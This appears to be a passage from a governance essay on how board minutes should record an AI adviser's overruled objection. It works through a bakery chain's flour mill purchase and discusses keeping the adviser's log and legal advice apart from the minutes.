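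Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reads the two Australian judgments together and proposes that a stranger reading the minutes should be able to tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. Neely concedes that two such different cases are thin evidence for a general rule, but the test is a good one for an overruled objection, because a court would want to see the directors' reasoning.

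Suppose the board of a bakery chain is considering buying a flour mill for $60 million. The mill is worth $70 million if its largest customer stays and $45 million if it leaves, so the purchase makes sense only if the chance of losing the customer is below 40%. The adviser puts it at 55%. After checking, the directors disagree, and the minutes could read:

> The AI adviser read the mill's contracts and accounts before it saw management's paper. It objected that the mill's largest customer might leave after the sale, and put the chance at 55%. Ms. Osei called the customer, which has renewed every year since 2017 and said it plans no change. The directors therefore put the chance at 20% and approved the purchase by five votes to one. Mr. Lund voted against because the customer would not commit in writing. The board will review its plans for the mill if the customer has not renewed by June 30.

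This records what the adviser knew, who checked its claim and why the directors reached a different number. It also keeps Lund's dissent separate from the AI's. If the minutes recorded only that "the board noted the AI's concerns", nobody could tell whether any director had considered them. If the adviser had raised no objection, the minutes shouldn't list its silence as a reason for approval.

The board should keep the adviser's original report in the adviser's log so that it can later check the 55% estimate against what happened. It should leave the full chat out of the minutes. Bell asks whether a company's opponents in court could obtain AI transcripts of board meetings, and whether such transcripts could accidentally waive the protection of legal advice, but leaves the answer to future cases. If the objection raises a legal question, the directors should put it to their lawyer and keep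 the lawyer's advice in a separate document.
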